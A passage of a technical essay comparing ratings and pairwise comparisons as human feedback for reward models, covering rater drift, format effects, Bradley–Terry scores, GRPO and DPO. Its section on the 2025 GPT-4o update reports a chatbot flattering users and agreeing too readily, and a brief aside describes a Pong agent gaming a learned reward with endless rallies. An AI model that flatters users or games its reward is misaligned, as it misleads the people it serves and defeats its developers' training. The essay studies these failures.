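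Ratings have the same problem. Jones and colleagues describe an older study in which examiners regraded scripts from 1963 and 1973 by the 1973 criteria. The syllabus had changed between those years, so the 1963 candidates got no credit for some of what they had achieved.

Jones and colleagues still think the exercise is useful. They argue that without careful studies, the examination system is "left to the mercy of opinion and speculation". Suspicions about past standards affect how people run examinations now, so evidence helps even if it reflects a present-day view. A developer could make a similar case for having June's raters compare January and June answers. Their choices show how far the model has improved when judged by June's values, which is probably what the developer most wants to know, but they don't show that January's users would have seen the same improvement.

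### Whether the format changes what raters value

Besides changing over time, the weights might depend on the format. Differences between two answers stand out when they are side by side, so a rater may give them more weight than when judging each answer alone.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot model. One group of 13 people scored each answer from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 chose the better answer in each pair or called it a tie. When the researchers converted the scores into preferences, the results differed from the direct comparisons on about 60% of the pairs.

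Most of this disagreement comes from ties. In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. Ratings easily produce ties, because two answers that both get a 6 count as equal even if the rater would prefer one. Raters using the comparison form were told to use the tie option sparingly. The formats produced opposite preferences in only 14% of the pairs. Among pairs where both formats produced a clear preference, they agreed about two thirds of the time.

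People also disagree with one another when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparison matched the verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agree about 63% of the time. The format may still have had some effect, since each format's verdict combined three people's judgments and should have been less noisy than one person's. But the effect is much smaller than the 60% figure suggests.

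It is also unclear which properties each format favored. According to Bansal and colleagues' abstract, people gave higher ratings to denser answers but preferred accurate ones in comparisons. One of their examples shows the opposite. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules. In the comparison, two of three people chose the denser answer, and one of them called the other answer boring. The people who gave ratings noticed that the denser answer broke most of the rules and gave it an average of about 2, against about 4 for the other.

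A second result is harder to put down to noise. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. They then measured how often the chosen answers beat those of a stronger model. When people judged by comparison, the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. The rating-trained reward model's lead in the second test is too small to mean much, but the comparison-trained one had lost its advantage. This suggests that people reward somewhat different things in the two formats. A developer who switched formats halfway through a project could therefore change how much each quality counts, even if the raters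 hadn't changed.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant features have more influence in one format than the other. Their four judges were openly available Llama and Qwen language models, so the results don't directly show how people behave. The researchers took pairs of chatbot answers, noted which one a judge preferred, and had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to keep the facts the same. The rewriting reversed the preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only about 9% of cases when the judges scored each answer separately.

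Some of those reversals may have been justified, because the rewriting could have made a clumsy answer clearer. Scores may also have seemed stable partly because they were less sensitive to differences of any kind. In a separate test with pairs of equally good answers, the judges gave both answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

Tripathi and colleagues addressed both doubts with a further test. They gave the judges formatting instructions that a computer could check, so there was a correct choice between an answer that followed all the instructions and one that broke some. Before any answers were rewritten, the judges usually identified the right one in both formats. When the bad answer was rewritten to sound more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two of the three instructions, while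 scores stayed about as accurate as before. The judges could evidently detect the mistakes, but gave them less weight when comparing a confident answer with a plainer one.

People might be less easily distracted if they had to mark the mistakes in both answers first, as the translators in Song and colleagues' study did.

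## What comparisons cannot show

Even if raters' values never changed, their comparisons would not show how good the outputs are in absolute terms. Suppose a reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first should win 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%, of comparisons. If the scores were −2 and −3, the first should still win 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

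### The undetermined constant

A developer trains a reward model on comparisons by adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training penalty is

−log(1 / (1 + e^−(winner's score − loser's score)))

Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the reward model's scores for both answers does not change the difference between them, and the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. A developer could add 5 to the scores of all answers about parking fines and subtract 5 from those of all answers about chest pain, and the model would fit the comparisons equally well. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of value.

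In 2017, Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to average zero and rescaled them to a constant spread, because comparisons left the position of the rewards "underdetermined". This is harmless for training, but a reward of zero then marks only the average. A simulated robot that did everything badly would have the same average reward as one that did everything well.

### When every answer is poor

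Suppose a chatbot gives four answers to a question about a medicine, and all four recommend a dangerous dose. A rater who has to choose will pick the least dangerous one, and the data will show the same win as if an excellent answer had beaten a good one.

The training method can discard the level too. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model produces several answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO then standardizes the rewards within the group to get a training signal for each answer. If four answers have rewards of −9, −8, −7 and −6, the best one gets a signal of about +1.3, and training makes it more likely. Rewards of 6, 7, 8 and 9 would produce the same four signals.

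A developer who compares only a model's current answers with one another also can't tell if they have all become worse. If every answer drops by three points on the raters' internal scale, the differences stay the same and so do the win rates. If the win rates moved towards 50%, the developer still couldn't tell whether the answers had become equally bad or equally good. Comparing current answers with stored old ones would reveal a decline.

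Pairwise comparisons can miss a drop in raters' opinion of both models. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise was similar after controlling for the type of prompt. It was also similar when the researchers followed votes from the same network address over time, so a changing crowd of voters can't explain it.

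Voters rejected both answers more often over time but ranked the models much as before. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share fell by several points in 2023, when there were far fewer votes, but showed no trend in 2024. This is good evidence that comparisons are more stable than absolute judgments. It also means that a developer who looked only at which model won would not have known that people were becoming less satisfied.

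Across the whole site, the average model in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet voters called both answers bad 20.6% of the time in August 2024, compared with 19.4% in May 2023. Chen and colleagues' model ratings don't reflect this, because they count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, the same as an ordinary tie. This is reasonable for ranking models, but it scores two bad answers the same as two equally good ones.

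### When the level matters

To pick the best of several answers to one prompt, a person needs to know only how the scores differ, not how high they are. If all the answers are dangerous, the least dangerous is still the best of them. GRPO's positive signal for that answer is therefore defensible, since the model would do even worse if it kept giving the others.

The same is true of choosing between whole models. Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding a constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change which model is best, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Every model has to answer every prompt, so every model's total changes by the same amount.

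The absolute quality of the answers matters when there are options other than choosing among them. A chatbot could decline to answer or pass the question to a person. A developer could postpone a release, or spend next month's budget on the topics with the worst answers. Rewards based only on comparisons can't settle these decisions, because the raters never compared the answers with those alternatives.

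Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add the missing alternative by letting raters reject both answers. They fix the score for rejection at zero. If the answers score a and b, then

P(rater rejects both) = 1 / (1 + e^a + e^b)

| Scores | Raters who reject both | First answer's share of the remaining choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 9% | 73% |
| −2 and −3 | 84% | 73% |

Adding a constant to both answers' scores now changes a prediction, so the data can determine the constant. But rejection depends on the rater's threshold, which can move. Rho and Lee also mention an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, whose raters could mark both answers as invalid. Its creators used that label only to remove those pairs before training.

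Scores with a meaningful zero can still be inaccurate. Rho and Lee tested their method with a small language model that continued film reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the rater and counted negative continuations as unacceptable. When the system wrote one continuation per prompt, the reward model approved 104 unacceptable ones. When the system wrote 32 and kept the one with the highest score, that number rose to 210, although the average quality improved. With more candidates, a bad one is more likely to get too high a score.

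Rho and Lee then wrote the continuations in two batches of 16, raised the score needed for approval, and stopped after the first batch if any continuation in it passed. Wrong approvals fell to 63, and average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. Real raters judging real questions would be much less predictable than a sentiment classifier.

### Scores for different prompts

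A reward model trained on comparisons has, in theory, no common zero point across prompts, but its scores can still help identify which prompts have good answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used six reward models to pick the top 30% of a pool of answers to 378 prompts. People had already rated the answers' helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

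The researchers then removed most of the information about level. For each prompt, they generated extra answers and subtracted their average score from the score of every answer in the pool. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It fell most with a reward model trained on comparisons, so that model's original scores must have contained some useful information about level.

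This probably happens because a single network scores the answers to every prompt. If it learns from some comparisons that factual errors make an answer worse, it may give low scores to every answer on a prompt where all of them contain errors. But the training penalty doesn't require this, so a developer who relies on it should check the scores against ratings.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained pairs of reward models that were identical except that one learned each prompt's average rating and the other learned only the differences within a prompt. At the larger of two sizes, the second model was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%), but the answers it selected across prompts had an average rating 0.12 points lower. A developer who tested only the rankings within prompts would therefore have chosen the model that was worse at selecting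 across prompts.

### Strength of preference

A simple choice between two answers also doesn't record how much better the winner is. This strength of preference is separate from how good the answers are, since one can be much better than the other even when both are very bad.

In their medical example, Whitfill and Slocum value correcting the dangerous error at 100 and each of the two style improvements at 0.2. The model that corrects the error therefore has the higher total value, 100 to 0.4, even though it wins fewer comparisons.

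The proof that comparisons can't always identify the preferred model uses an even simpler case. Model A is better on one prompt and model B is better on another. Two developers agree on this, but they want different models because the first cares more about A's prompt and the second cares more about B's. They would make the same choice in every comparison, so their data is identical. Any training method that uses only this data must give them both the same model, so one developer gets the wrong model however many comparisons they collect.

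Such trade-offs occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test pairs during direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The penalty fell on average but rose on 27% of the pairs. DPO made the model worse on some prompts while improving it on others, with no information about which prompts people cared about most.

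The researchers used the amounts that people said they would pay for better answers to train a version of DPO in which the difference between two answers' scores has to match the amount w:

penalty = (better answer's score − worse answer's score − w)²

On new pairs, this version's squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% lower than ordinary DPO's. This is good evidence that the amounts aren't just noise and that win probabilities are a poor substitute for them. It is weaker evidence that the new method trains better models, because only this version was trained to predict amounts.

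Three further experiments tested the models themselves. In the first, people judged two models that differed on only three prompts, and also said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. This was a fairly easy test of the amounts, because people could have based their overall preference on the amounts they gave for the three prompts.

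In the second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the exact difference in quality between each pair of answers. A model trained on those differences earned about 50% more reward on average than one trained only on which answer won. The amounts people give are much less precise, and nobody in the main study had to pay what they stated.

The third experiment used the human amounts to train a chatbot:

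| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with each pair weighted by its amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As intended, the amounts made the model better on the pairs people cared about most and worse on style. But neither version was much better than chance at ranking the preferred answer higher, and both lost to GPT-4 more than 94% of the time. The experiment supports the idea that strength of preference is useful, but it doesn't show how much it would help a strong model.

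Choi and colleagues got better results by discarding the size of the differences between answers. They changed GRPO so that the best answer to a prompt always gets a signal of +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced in between. This version improved faster than ordinary GRPO on tasks such as summarization. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Choi and colleagues discarded a reward model's estimates, which they and Whitfill and Slocum all consider unreliable, and didn't test amounts that people had stated directly. Their modified GRPO also gives a trivial improvement on one prompt the same weight as a vital one on another, which is the problem in the medical example.

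The amounts don't show how good an answer is, because they are "still relative", as Whitfill and Slocum put it. If someone would pay $100 for the corrected medical answer, the correction matters a great deal, but the new answer could still be unsafe. Graded choices such as "much better" have the same limit, because an answer can be much better than a terrible one and still be poor. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models that predict such grades to within one level about 85% of the time, but the grades they predict are still relative.

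### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic; it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had tried the new version with a small number of users before the release and looked at their side-by-side preferences, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and how they used it. These tests suggested that users liked the update. Most other evaluations also looked good, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

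Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They add that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. The two accounts don't quite match on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, while three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

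The GPT‑4o case shows that users can prefer a version that its developer soon judges unfit for release. It is much weaker as an argument for ratings over comparisons, because a user who enjoys flattery can reward it in either format. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is an absolute judgment, and those ratings were among the signals that did not prevent the release. They may also have contributed to the problem. OpenAI had added them to the model's training, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

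Users placed the flattering answers high on their internal scales, and absolute ratings would have recorded that, so the missing constant wasn't the main failure. A direct test for sycophancy, with a limit the model had to meet, would have been more useful, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include one.

OpenAI's next step shows more clearly that comparisons lose the absolute level. The company went back to the version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version. The March version was presumably also the one that the April update had to beat in the user tests. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Hundreds of millions of people therefore went from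 a very sycophantic chatbot back to a less sycophantic one that still flattered them too much.

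## Which kind of feedback trains better models

Developers might accept losing the absolute level if comparisons trained better models. Experiments disagree on whether they do, partly because they test two different things: how consistently people can give each kind of judgment, and how easily a reward model can learn from it.

### Why RLHF started with comparisons

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave them much more consistently than scores, especially for simulated robots and for stunts such as a backflip. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to respond. The paper gives no figures for the consistency of people's scores, so readers cannot check this finding.

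The researchers also ran an ablation (an experiment that changes one part of a system to measure its effect) in which they changed what the reward model learned to predict. In both versions, a program with access to the task's true reward replaced the human rater. In the standard version, the program reported which of two clips had earned more reward. In the altered version, it reported each clip's exact total, and the reward model learned to predict these totals by minimizing the squared error. Each robot task used 700 synthetic labels, and each Atari game used 5,500.

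On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores. Christiano and colleagues think this is because reward sizes varied so much. Suppose one clip earns 1,000 and another earns 5. A 10% mistake on the first adds 10,000 to the squared error, while predicting 10 for the second adds only 25, so the reward model mostly learns to get the large totals right. A comparison requires it to learn only which total is larger. On the Atari games, the researchers avoided this problem by reducing the rewards to little more than their sign, and neither format was consistently better.

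This result provides very little evidence about human raters. The program never misjudged a clip or became stricter, so the result shows only how well a network learns from each kind of label. A scale from 1 to 5 also can't produce the enormous range of values that made the robots' totals hard to predict. The researchers trained agents on people's comparisons but report none trained on people's scores. On most robot tasks, people's comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient.

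### Scores in machine translation

A year later, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested both formats with real people in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Their starting point was a translation system for online shopping that hadn't improved after training on 148,000 star ratings from users. Researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable.

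Kreutzer and colleagues took 400 German sentences from TED talks and two English machine translations of each, 800 translations in all. Sixteen students scored single translations from 1 to 5. Fourteen chose the better translation in each pair or said they had no preference. A quarter of the material came up twice, to check whether the students agreed with themselves. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha:

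| | Scores | Standardized scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.231 | 0.282 | 0.239 |
| Raters' agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most self-consistent raters | – | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Agreement without the most disputed translations | – | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Agreement between raters was almost equal for the two methods until the researchers standardized each rater's scores, which they couldn't do with comparisons. The students contradicted themselves less when comparing and found it slightly easier, but with so few raters the difference in self-consistency could be due to chance.

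Neither format was clearly more reliable in the study that produced the figures 0.51 and 0.39, although *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) later cited them as proof that comparisons aren't easier to judge in machine translation. The figures come from only 8 of the 16 scorers and 5 of the 14 comparers, whom the study's researchers had selected with different cutoffs for self-consistency. When they removed disputed translations instead of inconsistent raters, comparisons came out slightly ahead.

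The reward models differed more. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one on the scores and one on the comparisons, then used both to rate 1,314 new translations. The correlation between these ratings and the amount of editing needed to turn each translation into a human one was 0.22 for the model trained on scores and 0.13 for the one trained on comparisons. When the reward models were used to train a translation system, its BLEU score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the first model and to 27.8 with the second.

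The raters probably didn't cause this gap, because it remained when the researchers repeated the experiment with artificial labels calculated from human reference translations. The correlations were then 0.26 for scores and 0.13 for comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that both reward models, especially the one trained on comparisons, had overfitted to the small dataset. A developer with hundreds of thousands of comparisons might not see the same disadvantage.

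This is compatible with the robot experiment because the translation scores all lay between 0 and 1 after rescaling, so a few huge values couldn't dominate the training. Which format is easier to learn from seems to depend on the range of the scores and the amount of data, which have little to do with human judgment.

### The same answers, rated and compared

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran a more closely matched test on chatbot answers. Raters working for NVIDIA saw a prompt with two answers and scored each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other properties. Then they chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs.

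The researchers trained reward models on each kind of data, always starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 language model from Meta. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is correct when it scores the better answer higher.

| Training data | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
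| Comparisons, ignoring how much better the winner was | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, counting stronger preferences more | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then comparisons with strength | 93.7% |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted into pairs | 92.9% |
| Comparisons with strength, then ratings | 92.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the feedback format "does not matter too much" as long as the training uses the strength of each preference. Their best result came from training on ratings first and comparisons second. They then moved the model's weights further in the direction of the second stage's changes, which raised accuracy to 94.1%.

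The comparisons seem to have added information that the ratings lacked, since converting the ratings into pairs didn't help. Coarse scores are a likely reason, because raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness score.

These differences are small, however. For each kind of training, the researchers reported the saved version that scored best on RewardBench itself, so luck could account for some of the gaps. When they removed 42 training prompts that overlapped with the test, the combined model's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 93.3%. The 0.3-point lead of ratings over comparisons is therefore best treated as a tie, and the gain from combining them needs to be replicated.

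The test also favors comparisons in one respect. It contains only choices between two answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't measure whether a reward model can recognize that both are poor. But the raters could see both answers while scoring them, which may have made their ratings more consistent than ratings of single answers would be.

Wang and colleagues then used their best reward model to train the Llama model further. With an algorithm called REINFORCE, the Llama model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, as judged by another GPT-4 model, rose from 55.7% to 85.0%. With the same reward model and a different algorithm, PPO, it reached only 58.6%, so the large gain wasn't due to the feedback alone. The experiment also can't show whether comparisons or ratings train better models, because the reward model was trained on both.

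Their closest test of that question used DPO, which needs pairs. The model trained on real comparisons won 52.8% of the time on Arena-Hard, and the one trained on ratings converted into pairs won 47.7%. Both did worse than the model they started from, although the one trained on real comparisons improved on two other tests. This supports collecting real comparisons for a method that requires them. It is weaker evidence about ratings, because the conversion discards their absolute level. The fairest test would have been to train chatbots with the two matched reward models, one from ratings and one from comparisons, but the researchers didn't do this.

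Studies of agreement don't settle the matter either. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers by comparison and by rating, at different times. Agreement about which answer was better, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for preferences inferred from the ratings. They found no evidence that comparisons were easier or less ambiguous than ratings.

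In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, and their rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than from ratings (0.697). Each expert made 612 comparisons but only 50 ratings for each property. This gave comparisons an advantage, but the researchers report that comparisons still did better when the number of judgments was equal. The gap tended to be larger for subjective properties such as artistic conception, so comparisons may be most useful for properties that are hard to describe on a scale.

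### Graded comparisons

Wang and colleagues needed grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" to make comparisons work as well as ratings. To use these grades in training, a developer has to decide how much each one should count. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring the preferred answer's score to exceed the other's by 3 for the strongest grade, and by 2, 1 and 0 for the weaker ones. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the ordinary training penalty by 1, 2 or 3, so a mistake about a "much better" answer counts three times as much as one about a "slightly better" answer.

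The two methods can penalize the same prediction quite differently. Suppose raters call one answer much better than another, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher. The model ranks the two answers correctly, but the margin method still imposes a penalty of 2.13 because the difference is less than 3. The multiplied penalty is 0.94.

Both methods fix the value of a grade in advance. So does *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which by default spaces the grades equally. *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes a way to learn these values from the data. If the reward model scores answer A above answer B by a lead of d, and t is the threshold for "much better", then

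P(rater calls A "much better") = 1 / (1 + e^(t − d))

Lower thresholds separate the weaker grades, and in the most successful version the same thresholds apply in reverse when B is better. The researchers trained three small language models on each of two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. The most successful version had the highest average in 7 of the 12 tests, so learning the thresholds often helps but doesn't always beat fixed values.

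Under the same formula, recalibration also affects graded comparisons. If d and t are both 2, the rater calls A much better half the time. If t rises to 3, that falls to 27%, even though neither answer has changed. If the lower thresholds stay the same, the rater still prefers A as often as before. But some pairs that the rater would have marked "much better" in January are now marked only "better", and under Wang and colleagues' method they count two thirds as much.

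The thresholds could also fall if successive versions of a chatbot become hard to tell apart. Raters might start to call a slightly better response "much better", similar to how Cooper and Yamagishi's listeners spread out their scores when they heard a narrower range of recordings. A reward model would then exaggerate the most recent improvements.

Clear definitions should make the grades steadier. Wang and colleagues told raters to choose "much better" if one answer was correct and the other wasn't, and "slightly better" only if the answers were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. Even with these rules, raters agreed only moderately on the grades, with a kappa of 0.49 before the researchers removed outlying judgments.

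*Beyond Binary Preferences* tests the effect of grading errors by moving training labels one grade up or down, with an equal chance of each. Even when every label had been moved, accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. The paper describes this as a test of systematic errors, but errors in both directions would largely cancel out. A rater whose threshold rises makes errors in one direction, so the result does not show that drifting grades do little harm.

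Learned thresholds could correct for a one-sided error that stayed constant throughout the dataset. But if the threshold was 2 in January and 3 in June, the method would learn a value in between, which would be wrong for both months. A developer might avoid this by fitting separate thresholds for each month.

The three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* doesn't show how stable grades are. It counted a judgment as consistent if the participant still preferred the same answer, even if "much better" had become "slightly better".

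### What developers collect

InstructGPT's developers trained its reward model on rankings and kept the 1-to-7 ratings for evaluation. According to Dsouza and Kovatchev, most recent work trains reward models only on binary comparisons, assuming that such data is of higher quality. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video, also calls comparisons the dominant approach in RLHF. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that datasets can also contain rankings, ratings and written critiques, and attributes the popularity of comparisons to their simplicity and natural fit with models such as Bradley–Terry. These practical reasons don't show that comparisons train better models. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) warns that developers may be missing the benefits of continuous scores by concentrating on comparisons.

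Some developers do use absolute ratings. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-4-340B reward model on them, and OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle private information, collects both kinds of feedback. People choose between two responses and also mark whether each one leaks something sensitive or leaves out something the task needs, so cases where both responses leak are recorded. The rewards used in training still come from comparing responses.

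The choice also depends on what the reward model is for. Wang and colleagues recommend models trained on ratings for filtering training data, because the scores keep the meaning of the original scale, where 4 is perfectly helpful and 0 is not helpful. A developer can then discard everything that scores below 3. Wang and colleagues' best model, whose final stage used comparisons, gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to about 2.7. An answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

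### Collecting feedback while the model improves

Developers need fresh judgments as a model improves, and raters may become stricter over the same period. Developers can't avoid this by collecting all the judgments before training starts. Christiano and colleagues tried that in another part of their ablation, and the results were poor because the reward model hadn't learned about behavior that appeared later. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played extremely long rallies.

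The training experiments provide little evidence about what happens when raters' standards change. Christiano and colleagues' contractors judged agents that were still learning, but each run took at most five hours of human time, and the researchers didn't report whether anyone's standards changed. The studies by Kreutzer, Wang, Dsouza and their colleagues all used fixed sets of outputs. They measured how noisy the judgments were or how well a reward model could learn from them, but didn't test whether a judgment meant the same thing months later. The closest evidence comes from outside this kind of training. MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with the virtual dog covered only three attempts, and Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena study analyzed more than a year of votes but didn't train a model on them.

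Drift in raters' standards could change which format works better. For example, suppose that in January a rater gives a 3 to answers at 50 on their internal scale and a 4 to answers at 70. By June, all the rater's thresholds have risen by 20 points, so answers at 70 get a 3 and answers at 90 get a 4. If the developer pools equal numbers of ratings from each month, half the labels for answers at 70 are 4 and half are 3. A reward model that minimizes squared error then predicts 3 for answers at 50, 3.5 for answers at 70 and 4 for answers at 90. The improvement from 50 to 90 is worth one point, when by January's standard it would have been worth two.

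Pairwise comparisons would avoid the distortion that moving standards cause in absolute ratings. If a rater prefers a response of quality 70 to one of quality 50 in January, and one of quality 90 to one of quality 70 in June, a reward model can fit both choices without shrinking either gap. An experiment that collected all its ratings in a single week would not show this advantage. The advantage could disappear if the rater had started to value different properties.

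To test how much this matters in practice, a developer could randomly assign raters to one format or the other, keep both groups for several months of training, and train a separate model on each group's judgments. New raters would need to judge the finished models, since the original raters might prefer the model their own changing standards had shaped.

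## The case for combining the two

Developers can collect both kinds of judgment, using comparisons to rank the outputs and a reference point to establish how good they are in absolute terms. The reference point could be a stored output, a set of ratings, or a question about whether an output is acceptable. A stored output never changes, but the other two depend on raters' standards, which can move.

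### Keeping old outputs in the comparisons

Suppose a developer stores the January model's answers, sets that model's Bradley–Terry score at zero, and pairs the stored answers with each new version's answers to the same prompts. If the April version beats the January answers 73% of the time, its score is 1. If the June version beats them 62% of the time, its score is 0.5, so the model has got worse since April. Graham and colleagues used a shared benchmark system in a similar way for translations from two different years.

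Chen and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena accidentally kept fixed models in its pool. A version of GPT-4 from June 2023 was still in the pool in August 2024, which helps put votes from different months on one scale.

A reference answer's score can be set at zero whether or not the answer is good, so the developer needs separate evidence of its quality to judge how good other answers are. For example, a lawyer might check the reference's advice about parking fines and find it correct. A new answer that usually beats this reference is then probably good too, unless raters prefer it because it is more charming.

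References also become less useful as models improve. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison provides p(1 − p) units of information about the gap between two scores, where p is the probability that the better model wins. An even match provides 0.25 units, but if the gap is 4, the new model wins 98.2% of the time and a comparison provides about 0.018. A developer could estimate a gap with a standard error of 0.2 from 100 even comparisons, but would need about 1,400 at a 98.2% win rate. Careless clicks also matter more. If they lowered the win rate by one percentage point, the estimated gap would fall from 4 to about 3.5. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found in simulations that estimates become especially unreliable once one item beats the other more than 91% of the time.

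The developer can replace an outdated reference with a newer one and compare the two references to link the scales. But each link adds error. Five links with independent standard errors of 0.1 have a combined standard error of √(5 × 0.1²), or about 0.22. A developer who measured a total improvement of 0.4 across those links couldn't be confident that the model had improved.

It is therefore possible to replace references too often. Suppose the newest model is 4 points ahead of the oldest and the developer can afford 2,000 comparisons:

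| Links from oldest to newest | Win rate in each link | Standard error of the total gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 69% | 0.24 |

In this calculation, one reference halfway between the oldest and newest models gives the best estimate, while a chain of five short comparisons gives a worse estimate than comparing the two models directly. The calculation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and that raters' values stay the same.

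The Bradley–Terry assumption is doubtful for versions of the same model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) fits a statistical model to Chatbot Arena votes. In the fitted model, a new version beats its predecessor more often than their scores against other models would suggest. In simulations from it, 1,000 direct votes between the two versions estimated the win rate with a typical error of 1.5 percentage points. When each new version faced unrelated opponents instead, the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula had a typical error of 3.0 points. With 3,000 votes the error was still 2.7 points, because most of it was bias. These simulations assume that the fitted model is correct, but they suggest that a developer's best reference is its own earlier version.

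### Fitting ratings and comparisons to one scale

A developer who has both ratings and comparisons can estimate a single set of scores from them. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, developed a method for images and video. It assumes that comparisons follow the simplest version of Thurstone's law and that ratings have a straight-line relationship with the same latent quality:

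quality = a × rating + b

One unit of quality is the gap between two items at which 75% of people prefer the better one. The number a converts rating points into these units, b sets the starting point, and c measures how noisy ratings are relative to comparisons. The method finds the quality scores and the values of a, b and c that together make all the ratings and choices most probable.

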